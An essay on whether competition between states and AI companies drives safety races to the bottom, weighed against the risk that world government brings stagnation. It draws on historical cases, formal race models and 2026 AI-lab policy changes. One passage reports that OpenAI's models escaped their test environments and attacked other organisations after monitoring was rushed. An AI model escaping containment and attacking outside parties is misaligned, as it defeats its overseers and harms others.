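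The First World War killed about 9 million soldiers and millions of civilians. Historians disagree about how far the arms race caused it. Germany had largely given up trying to match the British navy by 1912, and the fighting began with a quarrel over Serbia. The race between armies probably mattered more than the naval race. Russia planned to enlarge its army greatly by 1917, and some German generals preferred to fight before then. Their chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said in December 1912 that if war was coming, it should come soon.

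Much of the period's invention would probably have happened without the arms race that made the war more likely. The United States had a small army and no dangerous neighbours, yet the telephone, the phonograph and the aeroplane all came from there between 1876 and 1903. American inventors did have commercial rivals, at home and in Europe.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In November 1969 President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, he was under pressure over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. He also gave up little, since the United States still had nuclear weapons.

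Former Soviet officials later said their leaders had not believed President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and had assumed the work was continuing in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the following year it set up Biopreparat, a weapons organisation disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. By the late 1980s the whole Soviet programme could produce anthrax by the ton and employed perhaps 60,000 people, by the higher estimates.

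In 1979, workers at Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines then ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, and anthrax drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths, but witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The wind was blowing away from the centre of a city of more than a million people, so the accident could have been far worse.

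*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes this as the only well-documented accident in an illegal state weapons programme since 1975, but says there were almost certainly others.

Distrust of the United States helps to explain why a Soviet factory was making anthrax in bulk inside a large city, but not why somebody forgot a filter. Because the programme was illegal, the authorities also had a strong reason to mislead the doctors treating the victims. Fatal leaks can also happen without a weapons programme. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a woman who worked in the building.

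According to *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union*, Soviet anthrax research also produced a vaccine that helped cut cases in cattle and people tenfold. The vaccine was developed from the 1930s onwards at an institute that was part of the weapons programme.

### Nuclear accidents and false alarms

The American government has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. In 1966 another bomber collided with its refuelling plane over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its bombs went off and scattered plutonium across the countryside.

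The Palomares bomber was carrying live weapons because the United States kept some bombers in the air, in case a surprise Soviet attack destroyed the rest on the ground. The air force stopped these flights in 1968, after a third bomber crashed, this time in Greenland, with four hydrogen bombs on board.

False alarms could have been more dangerous, since a missile takes only about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries. In November 1979 data from a training exercise got into the American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The following June a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a mistake, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

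Officers on both sides had other ways to check a warning, so none of these alarms would necessarily have led to war. But the lack of a nuclear exchange is weak evidence that the Cold War was safe. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year for the 42 years from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, the chance of avoiding one would still have been about 66% (0.99⁴²).

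### A model in which the fastest team wins

A safety race to the bottom is competition in which each party cuts precautions because it expects its rivals to do so. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of one, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
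- It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between them.

Suppose there are two teams, and µ and hostility are both 1, so each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Neither knows how capable anyone is. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.008. It loses 0.005 from the extra 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is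 larger than the loss, so the team benefits from cutting safety.

The same calculation applies to the other team, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. There, a further cut gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and costs 0.005, so neither has a reason to change. The chance of disaster is then 50%. With *n* teams, the general solution is:

s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ at 1, to show how the chance of disaster changes.

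| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostility and extra teams make disaster more likely in every column. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which doesn't arise with these numbers. Extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because they make a weak and reckless team less likely to win.

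Surprisingly, better information makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut precautions. Suppose hostility is 1 and everyone knows that team A's capability is 0.7 and team B's is 0.6. If A chose any safety level above 0.1, B could win by taking even fewer precautions, and would prefer that gamble to losing. A therefore chooses 0.1 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If B's capability were only 0.1, A could stay ahead with a safety level of 0.6.

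### Which assumptions drive the results?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to finish takes the whole prize and that cutting safety always saves time. If the runner-up could still do good business, or if unreliable systems drove customers away, each team would have less reason to cut safety. They also assume the teams choose independently, although they suggest building trust or merging projects could help. The result also depends heavily on how much skill counts. If it counted for twice as much (µ = 2), two fully hostile teams that knew nothing about anyone's capability would choose complete safety.

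A team with no rivals would also choose complete safety in this model, because teams in it cut safety only to get ahead of rivals. The model therefore isn't evidence that a world with one developer would be careful. Soviet nuclear power had no commercial competitors, but in 1983 its engineers discovered a dangerous flaw in the control rods of one type of reactor and did not properly warn the operators. A reactor of that type exploded at Chernobyl three years later.

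In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a more detailed model in which companies divide their computing power between research and customers. Three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a forecasting group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that the companies race at that speed, so the figures illustrate how much a common rule might help but don't measure how dangerous the real race is.

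In Gan's model, delay helps mainly because safety research accumulates. A year of that research cuts the later danger by nearly two thirds. If the research achieved nothing, delay could be harmful, because people would spend longer living with dangerous systems.

Gan's result on openness seems to contradict that of Armstrong and colleagues, but the two concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues consider companies that know how close their rivals are, which makes them hurry. In Gan's case, every company immediately publishes its discoveries, so hurrying would not put any of them ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule.

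*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in races by pairing 338 participants, who chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. When they then looked for other patterns, they found that seeing a rival make an unsafe move raised a player's odds of making one next by roughly 80% to 90%. Players who were behind also took more risks, like Moltke's generals, but this effect was statistically weaker.

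These patterns need a new test because the researchers looked for them only after their original predictions had failed. The setbacks also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone.

### AI safety commitments under competition

Anthropic provides the clearest example of competition weakening an AI safety commitment. In 2023 it promised to pause developing its models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one company paused while less careful ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing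 ahead".

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition when it announced the new policy. It said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, and that the strictest security standard was not currently possible. A company might also blame its rivals for a change it wanted anyway.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and that the old promise already had an escape clause. According to the policy, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore weakened a promise about the future because of what its competitors might do. This is milder than the race in the model but follows the same reasoning.

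According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to be quick so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. A security executive at another company said that OpenAI had focused more on beating its rivals than on protecting its own systems. That is an outsider's opinion, and companies without close rivals also rush to meet deadlines.

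Rivalry with China has affected American policy too. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he issued a second order calling for policies to sustain American dominance in AI. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the first order, and he also objected to regulation on other grounds, so it is hard to say how much China mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that countries "may face trade-offs" between safety and progress, particularly if they think others are not taking similar precautions.

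### Restraint despite competition

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI said it would follow (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), OpenAI also paused the training of its most advanced models that month and decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which is better evidence of restraint than signing a statement.

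On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers of checks are controls on the models, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company gains as much as before from getting ahead.

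Chinese commentators were suspicious of the American companies' motives. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described the September statements as an attempt to keep control of the market and pointed out that the same companies were still expanding their computing power and preparing new models. Experts thought Trump and Xi Jinping were unlikely to agree on a slowdown at their planned meeting that month, according to Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

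### Which rivalry would a world government end?

A world government would end military competition between the United States and China, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers. Most of the direct evidence from 2026 concerns competition between companies. When Anthropic explained why it dropped its promise, it referred to other developers, whatever their country.

The rivalry between companies is connected to the rivalry between states, though. A national government can stop its own companies from undercutting each other on safety by giving them all the same rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that regulation can sometimes control races to the bottom within a state but that this is much harder between states. A government that fears China may also refuse to regulate companies it could easily control. A world government would not have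 that excuse, but it might still choose not to regulate companies that were influential enough. The United States could impose a common rule on American companies now if it were willing to risk losing part of its lead.

### How rivals can make each other safer

Independent states can expose each other's failures. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing to the world for two days. Then workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive dust on their shoes, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

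The Soviet biological weapons programme came to light in a similar way. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what the organisation was doing. Kanatjan Alibekov, its deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. If a world state had run a secret programme like this, neither man would have had an exit option, and no foreign government would have pressed for an explanation.

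Rivals also deter each other. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, and fear of nuclear retaliation is a plausible reason. After the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a direct line between their capitals to make an accidental war less likely. A world state could not fight a foreign war, but no foreign power could deter it from attacking its own people.

Competition sometimes raises standards too. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one in 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so. In the new version of its policy, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguards that are more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", but it has gone furthest on measures that require little sacrifice,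 such as writing a policy, which is much easier for a company than postponing a model.

### What research on regulatory races has found

Economists and political scientists have looked for races to the bottom in tax, labour and environmental rules, and have found the best evidence in corporate tax. The average rate in OECD countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% by the mid-2020s. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano found in 2008 that governments responded to each other's tax rates, but mainly where capital could move freely between countries.

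The evidence on the environment is much more mixed. In 2007 David Konisky studied how strictly American states enforced federal pollution laws. In a race to the bottom, a state would respond when its competitors became laxer but not when they became stricter. Konisky found that states responded to their competitors, but not in this lopsided way. David Wheeler found in 2001 that urban air pollution had fallen in China, Mexico and Brazil while those countries were attracting a large share of the foreign investment going to developing countries. One explanation is that pollution controls are a small part of most companies' costs, so few companies move to avoid the rules.

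Labour standards are closer to tax. In a 2013 study, Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati examined 135 countries over 18 years and found that weaker standards in some countries tended to go with weaker standards in others. The link was stronger for how countries treated workers in practice than for their laws, and strongest among countries whose standards were already low. Something similar could happen with AI if companies kept their published safety policies but gave their testers less time.

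## Weighing permanent stagnation against catastrophe from racing

Weighing these two dangers means putting a world that has stopped inventing on the same scale as one that has destroyed itself. Nick Bostrom calls both existential catastrophes, meaning events that wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he sorted such catastrophes into four classes:

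- Human extinction, if it happens before technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a dismal form that nobody can put right. Assadi's economy without consciousness would be an example.
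- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes a related category in *The Precipice* (2020), the unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form it can never escape. This doesn't require a tyrant, because most people might want to live that way. One of Ord's examples is a world that permanently gives up technological progress and so is eventually destroyed by a natural disaster.

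A peaceful world that permanently stopped inventing would belong in Bostrom's second class of catastrophe, because he measures a catastrophe by what humanity could have achieved. Still, it seems odd to call such a world a dystopia. If ten billion people lived as comfortably as Danes do now for a million years, there would be about 125 trillion lives of 80 years each, roughly a thousand times as many people as have ever lived. However, people would keep dying of diseases that further research might have cured. Stagnation and extinction can belong to the same category without being equally bad, so any comparison of the two has to include an estimate of what life in the stagnant world is worth.

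A permanent ban on one technology wouldn't usually count as permanent stagnation. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that AI is an exception, because without it humanity would probably never settle other stars or protect itself from every natural disaster. But people made enormous progress in medicine and energy before AI was much help, so giving it up might only delay those achievements.

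### A comparison over ten centuries

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. Jebari and Adler point out that if the risk per century stayed constant, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would reach 84%. The question is how much risk of stagnation would be worth accepting to lower that chance.

Let *d* be the risk of catastrophe per century in a divided world and *u* the risk in a unified one. Their chances of surviving ten centuries are (1 − d)¹⁰ and (1 − u)¹⁰. Let *s* be the chance that unity leads to permanent stagnation. For now, count stagnation as no better than extinction, and assume a divided world never stagnates. Unity is then the better choice if

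(1 − s) × (1 − u)¹⁰ > (1 − d)¹⁰

which rearranges to

s < 1 − [(1 − d) / (1 − u)]¹⁰

If unity cuts the risk of catastrophe from one in six to 5% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries rises from 16% to 60%. Unity is then the better choice unless its chance of causing permanent stagnation is above 73%. If unity only cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, that threshold falls to about 10%, because a fairly safe world has much less to gain from unity.

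| Risk per century, divided | Risk per century, unified | Survival, divided | Survival, unified | Unity wins if its chance of stagnation is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 5% | 16% | 60% | 73% |
| One in six | 10% | 16% | 35% | 54% |
| One in six for two centuries, then none | 5% for two centuries, then none | 69% | 90% | 23% |
| 2% | 1% | 82% | 90% | 10% |

All of these inputs are guesses. Ord offered his one in six as a personal judgement, and he doesn't expect the risk to stay constant. He gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential, but a constant risk of one in six per century would reduce the chance of survival to below half after four centuries. The third row may therefore be closer to his view than the first. If the danger will pass within two centuries anyway, accepting a 50% chance of permanent stagnation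 to escape it would not be worthwhile.

The 5% figure is probably optimistic. Unity would have to remove 70% of the one-in-six risk to reach it. Ord attributes more than half of that risk to AI, and much of the evidence on AI races concerns competition between companies, which a world government would not automatically end.

Nobody has a good estimate of the chance of stagnation either. Caplan's 5% is for a world tyranny lasting a thousand years, which is different from stagnation. A divided world might also stagnate, for instance if its governments all adopted the same bans. If its chance of stagnating is 20%, the threshold in the last row rises from 10% to 28%, because the divided world is then a less attractive alternative to unity.

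### Adding a value for life in the stagnant world

Now let *v* be the value of the stagnant world, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a surviving world that still innovates is 1. Let *c* be the chance that a stagnant world eventually recovers, and assume that a late recovery is as good as never having stagnated. Stagnation then costs (1 − c) × (1 − v) on average, where before it cost 1, so the condition becomes:

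s < {1 − [(1 − d) / (1 − u)]¹⁰} / [(1 − c) × (1 − v)]

The next table shows the threshold for several values of *v*, with no chance of recovery.

| Value of the stagnant world | Threshold if risks are one in six and 5% | Threshold if risks are 2% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (as bad as the innovating world is good) | 37% | 5% |
| 0 (no better than extinction) | 73% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 13% |
| 0.8 | Unity always wins | 48% |

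A 50% chance of recovery doubles each threshold, up to a maximum of 100%. In the high-risk case, anyone who values the stagnant world at more than about 0.27 should prefer unity even if stagnation were certain, because a 60% chance of 0.27 is worth about as much as a 16% chance of 1. In the low-risk case, the decision depends much more on how likely stagnation is and how bad it would be.

A stagnant world also looks better over a thousand years than over longer periods. At a risk of 5% per century, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten centuries but only a 0.6% chance of lasting a hundred.

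### Why standing still may be dangerous

*Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes the choice between technological stasis and progress as "a risk-risk tradeoff". It rejects the assumption, which people often make, that the world would stay about as safe as it is now if technology stopped changing. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) work out when progress is the safer choice.

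Their first model deals with what they call state risk, which comes from technologies that already exist. Let δ(A) be the annual risk of catastrophe at technology level *A*, and let *g*(A) be the speed at which civilisation passes through that level. The cumulative risk is:

X = ∫ [δ(A) / g(A)] dA

and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Each level of technology adds its annual risk multiplied by the time civilisation spends there, so moving twice as fast through a dangerous period halves the risk from it.

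If today's technology carries a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe and civilisation needs 200 years to reach safety, it has an 82% chance of getting there. If it needs only 100 years, the chance is 90%. If it stagnates at today's technology, it has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare stagnation to repeatedly sending the world back to 1924. The risk may have been lower in 1924, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs each time.

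This model assumes that civilisation can reach a safe level of technology. If no such level exists, catastrophe is certain however fast technology develops, so hurrying can't make it more likely.

A second model gives a reason why risk might fall. In this model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous if nobody responds, but it also makes people richer. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Risk rises and then falls, as pollution sometimes does when countries develop. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. For risk to fall, society must always be able to reduce it by holding consumption steady and spending all additional output on safety. Each doubling of consumption must also be worth less than the one before. Otherwise people never spend enough on safety, and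 catastrophe is certain in the long run.

In an illustrative simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's annual risk at 0.1% and find a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, even under assumptions that favour faster progress. Stopping technological progress for ever reduces it to zero.

Aschenbrenner put the argument more bluntly in a magazine article: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". In an early version of the argument, he was more guarded and warned that a catastrophe may be impossible to avert under some conditions.

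### Objections to the growth model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term "transition risk" for dangers that come from the act of developing a technology, as in Bostrom's draws from an urn. Doubling the speed of research halves the length of the dangerous period, so the total risk stays the same if the annual risk doubles, and doubles if the annual risk quadruples. If transition risk is the only kind, stopping research completely is the safest path.

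Most real technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took this to mean that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But the 2024 version says that it isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies. In the second model, growth leads to safety mainly because richer societies regulate more strictly.

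The argument also concerns progress that speeds up safety measures along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, and there acceleration can eliminate a world's chance of survival. An arms race may be like this, since rivals have a strong reason to speed up weapons and much less reason to speed up protections.

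*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a different answer by assuming that doing science now starts the dangerous period sooner but does not end it sooner. It models a one-year pause in science when science is about to make engineered pandemics possible. Without the pause, the world spends an extra year in danger, and the expected loss is at most one year's extinction risk multiplied by the value of everything that would follow. Much of the disagreement with Trammell and Aschenbrenner is about whether new technology is what ends the danger.

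A commenter called Carl raised another problem in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Governments spend money on dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that fear doesn't go away when they get richer. The United States is many times richer than it was in 1950 and still maintains thousands of nuclear warheads.

This objection matters a great deal for world government because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has a single planner who chooses safety measures for everyone, and a world state would come closer to having one than today's rival governments do. Their argument therefore supports a unified world that keeps innovating, and it counts against unity only if unity stops growth.

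It also applies less to a peaceful stagnant world than it seems to, because policy can reduce risk without new technology. The number of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, mainly through political decisions. A world government could presumably go further. If it removed every danger that people create, only natural ones would remain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that these have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, or at most about 0.1% over a thousand years. But a world state could not erase the knowledge of how to make a virus, and without new medicine its defences would never improve.

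### MacAskill on stopping halfway

The philosopher William MacAskill worries that technological progress could halt at an unsustainable level. A civilisation that stopped inventing in 1920 would have had to keep burning coal and oil, without nuclear reactors or modern solar panels to replace them. Scott Alexander's review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) describes a similar problem today. People can already build nuclear weapons and engineer dangerous germs, but they can't reliably defend against either. Staying at this level for thousands of years would give them many opportunities to destroy themselves.

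MacAskill thinks such a halt could happen without a world government. Technological progress per person is already slowing, and birth rates are falling almost everywhere, so there may eventually be too few researchers to keep progress going. Slow growth could also make people more protective of what they have, which would slow growth further. This resembles Mokyr's account of vested interests, except that it could happen in every country at once.

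Alexander objects that avoiding stagnation helps only if it speeds up good technologies, such as defences against nuclear weapons, more than bad ones. He thinks nobody can ever be sure of that. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone choosing which research to support, but it would be an equal problem for a world government that tried to stop only bad technologies.

A civilisation that collapsed might also find it harder to start again. MacAskill points out that the Industrial Revolution relied on coal near the surface, most of which people have since burned, though enough may be left to industrialise once more. If a stagnant world state fell apart violently, its successors would have to rebuild with fewer resources. *Why safety is not safe* notes that when earlier civilisations faltered, others outside them could carry on.

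### A pause is different from stagnation

A temporary pause gives up much less than a permanent halt. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between the two kinds of risk to AI. During a pause, there is no danger from training a stronger model, but existing models remain dangerous. As in Gan's other model, delay is worthwhile mainly because safety research accumulates.

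In Gan's scenario, a company developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it spends up to a year on safety research and then resumes at its old pace, the chance falls to about 8%, even under a fairly pessimistic assumption about how productive that research is. The starting figures again come from a forecasting group's judgements.

The pause can't last longer because a rival would take the lead. If safety research were only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, the company would need nearly six years to reduce the risk to the proposed limit, even using all its computing power. A unified world could pause for those six years, but it could also pause for sixty because no rival would be pressing it to resume.

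### What moral outlook changes

The harm from such a long delay depends on whose lives count. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated that if humanity could eventually settle the surrounding group of galaxies, each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion human lives, even without any computer-based minds. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so losing 1% of the future means losing at least ten million years. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over ten million years.

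This argument applies only to delays that end. A permanent halt on Earth would lose nearly all the lives Bostrom counts, so on this view *v* is close to zero, even if everyone in the stagnant world is happy. The chance of recovery matters a great deal, because a world state that stagnated for ten thousand years and then recovered would have lost only 0.001% of a billion-year future. Someone who holds this view should worry much more about whether a world state could last forever than about how long a temporary one might last.

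Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, says Bostrom's argument relies on four assumptions, none of which he finds overwhelmingly compelling:

- Two galaxies full of people are twice as good as one.
- Replacing everyone alive today with a different but equally good civilisation would be no loss.
- The civilisation that eventually spreads through space will be as valuable after a long delay as it would have been without one.
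- A life in the distant future counts as much as a life now.

The numbers depend heavily on the fourth assumption. If the value of the future shrinks by 1% for each year of delay, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of about one year. If it shrinks by 0.1%, the same cut is worth about ten years. But many philosophers think it is wrong to discount people's lives just because they come later. Discounting at 1% a year would make one death today worse than 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

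Barnett's best objection is to the third. If human values are so fragile that a slight error in an AI's goals could ruin the future, a million years of cultural and biological change could ruin it too. This objection is persuasive over a million years but much less so over thirty. It also doesn't show that people's values would get worse rather than better.

The second assumption matters most to people who think morality is mainly about those who already exist. Bostrom also considered this view in 2003, arguing that if nobody alive today will live to benefit from settling space, extinction would shorten each present life by perhaps 40 years. He considered that a huge disaster, but one comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. If some people might live long enough to benefit, they have a strong reason to want progress to be fast as well as safe.

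Carlsmith put an average person's chance of dying in a given year at 0.75%. If advanced technology would prevent nearly all those deaths, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is worth a delay of about 16 months (1 ÷ 0.75 years) to people alive now. Barnett cites work by the economist Chad Jones suggesting that people might accept a surprisingly high risk of extinction to get advanced AI sooner.

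People who count only present lives should also ignore most of the ten centuries. Suppose the risk over a single century is one in six for a divided world and 5% for a unified one. If stagnation is as bad as extinction, unity is the better choice when its chance of stagnation is below about 12%. But someone alive today might find a peaceful stagnant world almost as good as any other. If she values it at 0.8, the threshold rises to about 61%. If she hopes that research will let her live for centuries, she would value it much less.

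People who care most about avoiding the worst possible outcome need to consider whether stagnation would be peaceful, because a permanent and cruel dictatorship could be worse than extinction. If four in five stagnant worlds were comfortable, worth 0.5 each, and one in five were a tyranny worth −5, the average would be −0.6. That would lower the high-risk threshold from 73% to 46% and the low-risk one from 10% to 6%. A divided world could also end in such a dictatorship, because the winner of an arms race might impose one on everyone else.

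### Choosing the path that is easier to reverse

People this unsure about both the risks and the values have good reason to choose a path they can change later. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom argues that people may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to find out and to steer the future accordingly. MacAskill similarly wants countries to try out different systems before any system becomes permanent.

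Extinction is the least reversible outcome. Among worlds that survive, though, division seems easier to reverse than unity. Independent states can still unite fifty years from now, but if unification proved to be a mistake, a world state might not allow its provinces to leave.

If a divided world faces a one in six risk of catastrophe per century, keeping the choice open for ten more years carries a 1.8% risk, compared with 0.5% at the unified rate. A decade of delay therefore raises the risk by about 1.3 percentage points, which could be worth accepting for good evidence about whether a world state would stagnate. If the risks per century are 2% divided and 1% unified, the delay adds only about 0.1 points, and the case for waiting is much stronger.

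Partial unity might reduce the danger sooner and still leave a way back. Compare a world state that cuts the risk to 5% per century with a looser union that cuts it only to 8%. Give each a 50% chance of stagnating, and count permanent stagnation as no better than extinction. If the world state has a 10% chance of recovering from stagnation and the union has a 90% chance, because its members can leave, then over ten centuries:

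- the world state has a 33% chance of a good outcome (0.95¹⁰ × 0.55)
- the looser union has a 41% chance (0.92¹⁰ × 0.95)

The union does better even though it is more dangerous. If each had only a 10% chance of stagnating, the world state would do better, by 54% to 43%. Reversibility is therefore most valuable to people who doubt they can design a world government that stays open to new ideas.

A right to leave doesn't guarantee that people can undo everything. Barnett notes that eastern Germans still vote differently from western Germans more than three decades after reunification, and he fears that the distrust created by a global police state would similarly outlast it. His essay also recalls the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist during the First World War. Between 1945 and 1948, Russell came to think that the surest way to avoid a nuclear war was to threaten the Soviet Union with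 atomic attack unless it accepted a world government. He later changed his mind, but that would have made little difference if the United States had taken his advice and the Soviet Union had refused.
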